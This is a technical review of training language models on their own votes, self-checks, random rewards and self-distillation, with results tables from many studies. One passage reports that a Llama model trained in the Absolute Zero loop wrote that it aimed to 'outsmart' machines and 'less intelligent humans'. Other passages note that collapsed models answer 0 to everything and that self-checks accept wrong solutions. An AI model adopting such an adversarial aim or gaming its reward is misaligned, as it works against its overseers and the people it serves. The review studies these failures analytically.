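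Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer that judged which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. No run collapsed with a design that cancels any shift common to all questions. When Ding added such a shift back, runs collapsed again, and nearly every run failed when the shift was strong enough. Ding had less success predicting collapse from the untrained network. The best method was right in 71 per cent of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time, although it did rank the runs by risk.

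In Ding's analysis, shared parameters can also protect a model. If becoming surer of one answer makes the model surer of its different answers to other questions, all the answers settle sooner and the common lean has less time to spread. When this effect is strong enough, the model doesn't collapse, however many questions there are. The same carry-over of sharpening would explain He and colleagues' two corrected problems.

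### What treating questions separately leaves out

Batch size explains much of the apparent conflict between Wilson and colleagues' results and He and colleagues' 25 single-problem runs, in which the model nearly always kept its initial answer. With one question per batch, the entire update comes from that question, so no other question can outweigh a wrong label. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of eight, a question's own gradient still caused 3 to 30 per cent of the change in its output. Repeating a few questions many times also lets the same errors add up.

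The question-by-question account therefore works well for small or repeated sets of questions. It also explains why agreement rises whether or not accuracy does, and why training on votes improves single responses far more than majority answers. It cannot explain why wrong majority answers become correct on unseen problems, why models improve when nearly all their training labels are wrong, or why a model can collapse into giving the same answer to every question.

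All three depend on *generalisation*, the effect that training on one question has on the answers to others. A vote adds no information about its own question, but a model that gets most questions right can use what it learns from them to correct its answers to others. Generalisation spreads habits just as readily, such as finishing with a readable answer, preferring short responses or answering 0 to everything. Reinforcement learning with neural networks has always involved this kind of transfer, so describing the loop as reinforcement learning does not leave it out, although the single-question derivations do.

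## Rewards from outside the model and rewards that carry no information

A gold reward depends on an answer that somebody worked out without the model's help. Because a consensus reward depends only on the model's own samples, the votes add no new evidence about which answers are right.

### What a closed loop can gain

Let $A$ stand for the correct answers to a set of questions, $\theta_0$ for the model's parameters before training and $\theta_1$ for its parameters afterwards. In a closed loop, $\theta_0$ and some random numbers unrelated to $A$ determine every question, response and vote. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

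$$I(A;\theta_1)\le I(A;\theta_0),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Repeating the loop doesn't get around this limit. Gold rewards do, because they depend on $A$ directly, though each one supplies at most one bit. If the model solves a problem one time in a hundred, the average is about 0.08 bits.

A model can still improve within the limit, because random sampling loses some of the information in the model and sharpening recovers it. On factual questions, sharpening can make a single response as accurate as a majority vote. If the model's probabilities already reflect all its information about those questions, further improvement requires outside evidence.

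The limit is much looser for mathematics. The inequality ignores how much computation an answer requires, so by its measure a model that contains the rules of multiplication already contains the product of any two numbers. In practice the model may need many attempts to find that product, and training can reduce this to one. Huang, Block and colleagues attribute this benefit to sharpening.

Crescent also relies on more outside information than it appears to. Sun and colleagues chose grade-school mathematics, where answers are short numbers that a program can compare, and wrote a bait prompt that asks for multi-step reasoning. The embedding network determines which questions count as alike. The largest human contribution is the pretraining data, from which the model learned most of its mathematics. The answer extractor affects the score of every response. A response without a readable answer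 can't win a vote, so even the consensus reward carries some outside information about format.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

A model can also judge its responses one at a time instead of counting votes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this helps. If a verifier gives response $y$ the weight $w(x,y)$, reweighting the generator $f$ produces a new distribution $f_w(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting change in accuracy, $J(f_w)-J(f)$. For a single question it equals

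$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where $u$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time, and accepts 80 per cent of its right responses and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 responses, it accepts 24 right and 28 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted responses is therefore 46 per cent, and the gap is 16 points, the increase over the original 30 per cent. If the model accepted right and wrong responses at the same rate, the gap would be zero whatever that rate was. Majority voting fits the same definition, with a weight of 1 for responses that match the most common answer and 0 for the rest.

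Sudoku shows why there can be a gap between solving a problem and checking its answer. Solving a puzzle requires searching through many combinations, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Trivia answers have no such easy check, because a model that never learned a fact has little basis for recognising it.

Song and colleagues tested both cases on base models that had received no chat training. They sampled 128 responses per question and had the same model judge each response once.

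| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy (per cent) | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy (per cent) | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia results fit the prediction. The sudoku results are more surprising, because the puzzles were only four by four and easy to check, yet only the largest models could benefit. A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models also had almost no gap, as did Llama-2 7B, the base version of the weaker model in Crescent. Among larger models, the gap relative to the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute.

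When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The pass@k score rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. After the first round, the two smaller models gained more than their gap could explain. Song and colleagues attribute the extra gain to format, because strict and lenient ways of reading the answers no longer gave different results. Measuring the gap before training separates the two kinds of gain, which comparing scores before and after training can't do.

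### Running code instead of voting

A model's judgement of its own work still comes from its parameters, so the information limit applies. The limit doesn't apply to a program that runs code, because its result for a given piece of code doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

*Absolute Zero* builds a self-training loop around the Python interpreter. One model both proposes and solves tasks about a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write the program from examples. When it has to write the program, it is given half of the examples, and Python tests the program on the other half. The only seed is a program that returns its input unchanged.

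Python first runs each proposed program and rejects any that fail, call unsafe packages or give different outputs on two runs. The recorded output becomes the gold label. When the solver has to find an input, Python accepts any input that produces the right output, whereas a vote would count different correct inputs as disagreement.

The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise it is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, so a task that the solver gets right one time in ten earns 0.9. Rewarding difficulty this heavily would be unsafe in R-Zero, which has only votes to distinguish hard questions from defective ones, whereas here every accepted task has an answer.

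| Average score (per cent) | Code before | Code after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

Averaged over code and mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4, ahead of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems (48.6). Models trained directly on mathematics problems did better at mathematics, with averages up to 45.8. On tasks like those in training, the larger coder models were still improving after 200 steps, while a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off. The results include no collapse.

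Training the proposer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average only from 45.4 to 46.8. Restricting the loop to predicting outputs lowered the average more, to 43.3, so the human choice of task types mattered more than the proposer's reward. There is no comparison with the same tasks and majority labels, which would isolate Python's contribution.

The interpreter checks only the answers, not the reasoning that leads to them. The trained Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and nothing in the reward discouraged this.

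Other outside checks work on the same principle. He et al. mention numerical tests of a proposed integral and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They also include rewards for predicting the next words of unlabelled text, which can teach a model facts that a compiler can't.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

In their own experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles from Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After the model wrote a solution, they asked it in a second prompt whether the solution was correct and used its yes or no as the reward. For comparison, they trained with gold rewards and with a reward for the model's average log-probability.

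Self-verification reached much higher accuracy than the log-probability reward on 1,000 held-out puzzles. Around step 200, the self-verification reward began to agree with the gold reward less often, as the model found solutions that its own check wrongly accepted. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50 per cent, while the gold reward kept rising. Neither run collapsed. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60 per cent accuracy and passed 80 per cent. It worked with both of the checking prompts tested, while the base version worked with only one.

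He and colleagues class this as an external reward. But the verdict comes from the model, so the reward can drift as the parameters change, just as a vote can. It may drift less because an accurate check depends on what the solution contains. Answering 0 to every puzzle would win every vote but fail any check that computes the sum.

The evidence that self-verification can replace voting is incomplete. He and colleagues didn't run majority voting on Countdown, and the log-probability reward is a weak baseline because it failed sooner than voting in their other experiments. A match of just over 50 per cent with the gold reward is also hard to interpret, because a coin toss would match it half the time.

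### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If votes carry no outside information about correctness, how much of the improvement depends on them? *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the same mathematics data in each run, changing only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
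|---|---|---|
| Gold | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced 79 per cent of the gain that majority-vote rewards produced. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards based on the correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

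The effect depends on the model. OLMo and Llama models mostly performed about the same or worse after training with random or incorrect rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found strong gains for Qwen but, with few exceptions, none for the other families.

They trace much of the Qwen result to a behaviour they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 per cent of its responses, although it could not run the code and generated the output itself. Those responses were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to more than 90 per cent. Averaged over the rewards, 58 per cent of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from plain language to code.

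Prompting the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training. It raised the model's score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. When Shao and colleagues withheld the format reward from responses containing Python, that reward stopped helping. The incorrect reward still helped under the same restriction, so the use of code doesn't fully explain the gains. Wrong labels may also be close to the correct answers, and a response can match one only if it states a readable answer.

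### Clipping, memorised tests and dormant skills

Gains from random rewards are harder to explain. A random reward doesn't depend on the response, so the advantages average to zero, and so does the ordinary policy gradient. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping, which typically caps the growth of a token's probability at a factor of 1.2. A token with probability 0.01 reaches that cap at 0.012, but for a token with probability 0.9 the cap would be 1.08, so clipping never limits its growth. Over many updates, this asymmetry could favour whatever the model already tends to write, including Python. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains became erratic and varied with the random seed. They kept this explanation in their 2026 revision.

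Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and training often improved the model without clipping and sometimes harmed it with clipping. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares typical sizes. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so a small but consistent correction could still matter over hundreds of steps.

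Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong for the data. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, and the 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving when it trained on harder problems. To explain this, they calculate how much useful advantage random labels destroy. With $n$ correct responses out of $G$, the expected loss is $n(G-n)/G$. This is 3 for either 12 or 4 correct responses out of 16, so it doesn't favour strong models as such. A smaller loss might make training steadier, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

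Memorised test questions may also explain why spurious rewards raise Qwen's scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen's completion rate was zero on LiveMathBench problems released after the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards shift Qwen towards retrieving stored answers.

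Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. They conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains. But long calculations with decimals differ from MATH-500 problems in more ways than being new, and the model may have had no unused skill at them for random rewards to bring out. They also found that the official chat template sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's score, and that much of its apparent gain from training only restores the score it gets without the template, so this part of the gain is an adjustment to format.

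Results from other models suggest that neither Python nor memorised tests can be the only cause. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, though it almost never wrote code there. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that random updates can make a skill more usable if the model already shows it in response to the prompt. Chen and colleagues' Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination than they suggest, because they report that both its base model and its teacher had seen MATH-500 material.

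Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. They note that a benchmark released before the model can make any reward look useful.

### Controls for a consensus experiment

Researchers can credit a gain to consensus only after showing that the same training does worse without it. Shao and colleagues recommend testing random and format rewards on models with different pretraining. The other controls below follow from the later disputes.

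| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random reward | The training algorithm strengthens existing habits whatever the reward |
| Format-only reward | The model learns only to state a readable answer |
| Several model families | The gain depends on one family's pretraining |
| Test questions newer than the model | The model recalls answers it has seen |
| Untrained model with its best prompt | The starting score is too low |
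| Several random seeds | The gain is luck |

The random reward should go to as many responses in each group as the vote would reward, because GRPO's advantages depend on that number. The prompt also matters. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant filler text could greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score.

By this standard, TTRL's large gain is weak evidence that voting helps, because it comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where random rewards also produce a 21-point gain. *Absolute Zero*'s largest gains are also on Qwen models and include MATH-500. SeRL's five-point gain on Llama is smaller but harder to dismiss, although it too lacks a random-reward run.

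For Crescent, Sun and colleagues also trained Llama3 without the vote, which is roughly equivalent to the random-reward control. With five worked examples in the prompt, that version did worse than the full loop, which is evidence that voting helped. They don't report this comparison for the much larger zero-shot gain, and much of that gain might have come from training on unselected answers.

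## The loop as pseudo-labelling, self-distillation and recursive training

Researchers trained image classifiers on their own predictions years before anyone rewarded a language model for giving its own most common answer. This technique, *pseudo-labelling*, is a form of *semi-supervised learning*, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The classifier predicts a class for each unlabelled example and then trains on the prediction as if it were a true label. Crescent does the same with answers in place of classes. With unlimited votes, its average update is $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\hat a)$, which is exactly the classification gradient with the model's most probable answer $\hat a$ as the label.

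### Clusters and confirmation bias

A classifier's *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which its two leading classes are equally probable. Semi-supervised learning assumes that examples form clusters and that most of a cluster belongs to one class, so a good boundary runs through the sparse regions between clusters. *Entropy minimisation* trains the classifier to be more certain about unlabelled examples. Because predictions are least certain near the boundary, this training pushes the boundary away from dense regions. He and colleagues trace rewards for a model's own confidence to this principle, but they base majority rewards on a separate assumption, that answers shared by many samples tend to be right.

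*CoVar* (2026) notes that, in practice, researchers usually minimise entropy by training on the classifier's own top class. Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling still differ when two answers are almost equally likely. If a model gives two answers and the more common one has probability $P$, entropy minimisation pushes towards it with strength $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ and a pseudo-label with strength $1/P$. At $P=0.55$ these are 0.20 and 1.82. Crescent's five-vote labels give an average push of 0.17 at the same $P$, so Crescent behaves more like entropy minimisation on such questions.

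For the cluster assumption to apply to mathematics, a cluster would have to be a set of questions that the model solves by one method. It can't be a set of questions with one answer, because two problems that require the same division usually have different answers. If the model usually applies the method correctly, training on its votes makes it do so more consistently, including on questions where a wrong answer used to get the most votes. That would explain why wrong majorities on unseen problems can become right, which the single-question derivations rule out.

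The same mechanism can spread errors. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term *confirmation bias* for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, their networks became much more certain of their wrong predictions as training went on. With 4,000 labelled photographs, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for training on the labelled photographs alone. With 500, pseudo-labelling did worse, at 52.4 per cent compared with 43.6. The comparison is rough, because the pseudo-labelling figures come from validation photographs and the others from test photographs, but it suggests that a classifier's own labels help it when it is already fairly good and harm it when it is not.

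Arazo and colleagues also had to penalise unbalanced predictions to stop their network from putting every photograph in the same class, which is the image classifier's equivalent of answering 0 to everything. With 500 labels and a weak penalty, raising the weight on entropy minimisation from 0.1 to 2 increased the error from 22.9 to 84.0 per cent, close to the 90 per cent of random guessing. With a strong penalty and the entropy weight still at 2, the error was 23.4 per cent. The penalty works because the ten classes are known to be equally common. Nobody knows how often each number should be the answer to a self-written mathematics problem, but a similar penalty could stop a model from drifting towards one option letter in multiple-choice tests.

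Their other remedy, putting at least 16 truly labelled photographs in every batch of 100, carries over more easily. With 500 labels, it reduced the error from 52.4 to 35.1 per cent, and to 13.7 per cent when combined with mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs and their labels. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop training on votes. The pseudo-labelling results suggest also training on examples from that set in every batch.

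In pseudo-labelling, the unlabelled examples are also useful in themselves, because real photographs show where the clusters lie. Human-written questions could do the same for a language model, even without answers, while questions the model wrote only reflect what it already expects. Human-written questions should therefore work better. In SeRL they did, but only slightly, and they had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test.

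### Using the vote as a hint

*Self-distillation* trains a model to do in one attempt what it can otherwise do only with more computation or more help. In Crescent, the extra computation is the vote over five answers, and the model learns by imitating a winning response. A newer method, *on-policy self-distillation*, lets the model write its own response and corrects it word by word. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the question $x$. As the teacher, it also sees a hint $c$, such as a worked solution. For a response $y$ that the student has written, training minimises

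$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the teacher, here a frozen copy of the starting model, and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to word $t$. At every point, the student moves towards the next word it would have chosen if it had seen the hint.

The hint normally comes from a gold solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces U-OPSD, which takes the hint from a vote instead. The model answers each question eight times. If at least half of the responses agree, the longest of those becomes the hint, and the student trains only on the responses that disagreed, which Crescent discards.

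| Average over five mathematics benchmarks (per cent) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.0 | 43.6 |
| TTRL | 41.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO with gold answers | 45.9 | 45.4 |
| Self-distillation with gold solutions | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| U-OPSD | 49.5 | 54.3 |

Using votes as hints thus achieved far more than using them as rewards with the same number of sampled responses. The lead over gold solutions is less certain. Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run and no repeated seeds, and under the default settings of their later tests the 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.1 instead of 54.3, a difference larger than the lead. The gains also shrink to about two points when the models reason at length before answering (Qwen3's "thinking mode").

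The final answer seems to matter less than the reasoning that comes with it. When the hint contained only the majority answer, the larger model scored lower than it had before training. A test of stricter voting doesn't show whether strict thresholds are harmful. With eight responses, a 90 per cent threshold requires all eight to agree, which leaves no disagreeing response to train on. The 44.4 per cent accuracy at that threshold is therefore in effect the score of an untrained model, compared with 58.6 per cent when only 30 per cent of responses had to agree.

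### On-Policy Self-Training

U-OPSD still needs questions from an existing collection. *On-Policy Self-Training* (OPST; Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, so it covers the whole self-training loop. The model receives a topic, such as college mathematics, and writes a question with a solution and an answer. It must then reach the same answer twice more, once from the question alone and once from a paraphrase. The loop also discards questions the student always answers the same way as the generated solution. The generated solution and answer then serve as the teacher's hint. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves slowly during training.

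Sick and colleagues compared three uses of the same generated data on two small Gemma 4 models. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the generated solution, GRPO rewards responses that match the solution's answer, and OPST shows the solution to the teacher.

| Average over three or four benchmarks (per cent) | Untrained | Fine-tuning | GRPO | OPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, without thinking | 38.3 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
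| Gemma 4 E2B, with thinking | 58.4 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, without thinking | 46.1 | 50.9 | 47.3 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, with thinking | 71.3 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 |

Sick and colleagues attribute the gap between fine-tuning and OPST entirely to using the answer as a hint instead of a target. But OPST also trains on the student's own responses, and its scores come from the averaged teacher, which did 1.8 points better than the student on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

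The MMLU results fit self-distillation well. Without thinking, the smaller model's score rose from 37.5 to 47.7 per cent after OPST. Better formatting can't explain this gain, because the test compared the probabilities of the answer options. With thinking, the model already scored 69.9 per cent before OPST, which added only 1.2 points. OPST therefore mostly improved the model's ability to answer without reasoning, on questions it could often already answer with reasoning.

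OPST is also robust to wrong answers. With the filters off and 75 per cent of the generated answers replaced by wrong ones, fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score to 33.1 per cent, while OPST still reached 40.8. This may only mean that bad hints have little effect on the teacher, since OPST reached 40.6 with no hint.

Accuracy on MMLU peaked after seven rounds and then stayed level, at 46.2 per cent after both 12 and 20 rounds. The averaging appears essential, because a teacher that copied the student after every update raised the score only to 38.1. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that OPST can only amplify knowledge the model already has, and that its checks do not catch errors the model makes consistently. They also acknowledge that they chose the topics by hand and tested only small models. They have no way to choose the number of rounds without labels. Training on three sets of topics at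 once lowered accuracy on MATH-500, which was not a target, by 4.9 points.

### What the hint contributes

If a hint works by revealing the answer, a wrong hint should do harm. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, using right and wrong solutions from a larger model as hints. On text problems, both improved Qwen3-4B by 1.95 points. On problems with pictures, a similar model gained 3.7 points from right solutions and 3.0 from wrong ones. Right and wrong hints changed the student's words in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 on text problems, compared with 0.89 for two different correct solutions. This is partly because 69 per cent of the student's responses hit the length limit before stating an answer, so the answer in the hint had little chance to matter.

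When the hints were the model's own correct solutions, the gain was only about one point. Li and colleagues' much larger gains came from models that were not in thinking mode. Radevski and colleagues' text model scored 71 per cent on AIME 2024 before this training, close to Li and colleagues' figure for the same model in thinking mode. A worked solution in the prompt may mainly make the teacher reason at greater length, which the student then copies. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of information about the problem itself, and *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) calls such teachers "thinking switches" in its full title. On text problems, even a solution to a different problem produced about half of the usual training signal.

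Self-distillation can itself be written as reinforcement learning. If the divergence runs in the other direction and covers whole responses, minimising it means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This is the penalised objective with $\beta=1$ and a reward for responses that the hint makes more probable. For a given hint, the reward stays fixed as the student changes, and it scores every word.

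In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, the versions closest to this formula failed. A policy gradient that scored only the words the student had written left the larger model at 43.5 per cent. Reversing the divergence produced endless repetition, and the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 99 to 33 per cent. Neither test is conclusive, because the student trained only on disagreeing responses, while the formula averages over all responses. Sick and colleagues' divergence also leans in the reversed direction, yet it works. Still, the results suggest that much of the benefit comes from comparing all possible next words, which a single reward per response doesn't allow.

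### Training on earlier models' output

Research on recursive training starts with a loop that has no reward. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines a series of models, each trained on unselected samples from the one before. Rare outputs disappear first, because a finite sample often misses them, and a later model can't recover what its training data lacks. Shumailov and colleagues call this *model collapse*. The term is broader than "collapse" as used for consensus rewards, because model collapse doesn't require a reward.

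In their simplest case, each model reproduces its sample exactly, and the series must end with a single output. The chance that a given output survives equals its original probability, so if two answers had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first would survive 60 per cent of the time. With five samples per question, the chance that two responses differ would fall by a fifth per round on average.

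The policy gradient leaves out this random drift because it gives only the average update, which is zero without selection. Language models drift less than this example suggests because they don't refit each question separately. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters and found that its predictions of real text got worse over the generations, but only slightly when each round kept 10 per cent of the original data.

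Later work showed that the outcome depends heavily on whether the old data are kept. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories, each model from scratch. Test loss rose when new synthetic stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. In a linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first generation's error. If the dataset grows but keeps no real data, the error still grows, but only logarithmically with the number of generations.

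Selection is the other remedy. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a filter that keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. For two classes and unlimited data, they prove that training succeeds completely if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and fails completely above it. The condition simply says that the right labels must outnumber the wrong ones after filtering. A checker that accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones has $p_\star=0.67$, so it would not rescue a model that is wrong 70 per cent of the time. Below the threshold, the remaining wrong labels do no lasting damage, because one set of parameters has to fit all the examples. This is a simple case of the error cancellation that Wilson and colleagues measured.

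Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model can select the best of its own outputs. A small network trained to compute the eigenvalues of matrices was right 20.2 per cent of the time. Its 50 most probable attempts included a right one in 60.4 per cent of cases, but the attempt it rated highest was right in only 19.2 per cent. Self-selection did work for news summaries. Llama-2 summarised many articles it had not trained on, and training on the summaries it rated most probable produced a better model. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the new articles, which added outside information. A model that writes its own questions gets no outside information from them.

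Recursive training becomes reinforcement learning when the samples are selected. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) assume that someone picks one of $K$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and that the next model trains on the picks. In the limit of large $K$, $t$ rounds give the same model as maximising $r$ with a KL penalty of $\beta=1/t$. If the reward is 1 or 0, each round then multiplies the odds of a rewarded response by $e$, as in the odds formula for votes with $\beta=1$. A small $K$ limits the change, because no response can become more than $K$ times as probable in one round. The equivalence requires a fixed reward, whereas votes change with the model.

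Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in real data at every round keeps the model close to the original distribution while still raising the reward. In image experiments, however, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from selections designed to mislead it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) extends the theory to repeated rounds with a biased checker, where improvement depends on how biased the checker is, how much it rejects and how much data remains. Later work is also less pessimistic about training on unselected data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses in which the severity of model collapse depends on strong assumptions.

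### Where the predictions differ

Crescent's zero-shot result fits self-distillation best, if worked examples count as help. The trained model's single answers beat the untrained model's votes, but not the untrained model's answers with five worked examples in the prompt. Self-distillation is a worse fit for TTRL, where the majority answers themselves improved by almost 19 points. Pseudo-labelling can explain that improvement, because training on one question can correct the answers to similar ones.

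The RL and pseudo-labelling descriptions both predict that, over many rounds, a model can grow more certain while becoming less accurate. Pseudo-labelling researchers had already found the failure in which a model gives every input the same answer. OPST's plateau shows that this failure can be avoided when the teacher changes slowly.

The evidence on question variety is the weakest. Crescent did worse without its diversification step, but that step also made the questions harder.

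| | RL with a consensus reward | Pseudo-labelling | Self-distillation | Recursive training | Best fit to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one round | The starting model's vote accuracy, if questions are separate | Can exceed vote accuracy if similar questions share a method | What the model can do with more samples or a hint | No gain without selection | Self-distillation for Crescent |
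| Many rounds | Reward keeps rising while accuracy may fall | Growing certainty in errors; one answer may take over | Levels off if the teacher is stable | Variety shrinks even without a reward | Pseudo-labelling for collapse under votes; self-distillation for OPST |
| Discarded samples | Useful as negative examples | No role | Show where the student needs correcting | Removing bad ones prevents decline | RL for NFT, with gold rewards; self-distillation for U-OPSD |
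| Question variety | Changes how often each kind of question counts | Real questions reveal which problems are alike | Matters where the hint changes the response | New inputs bring outside information | Pseudo-labelling and recursive training, weakly, from SeRL and the news summaries |
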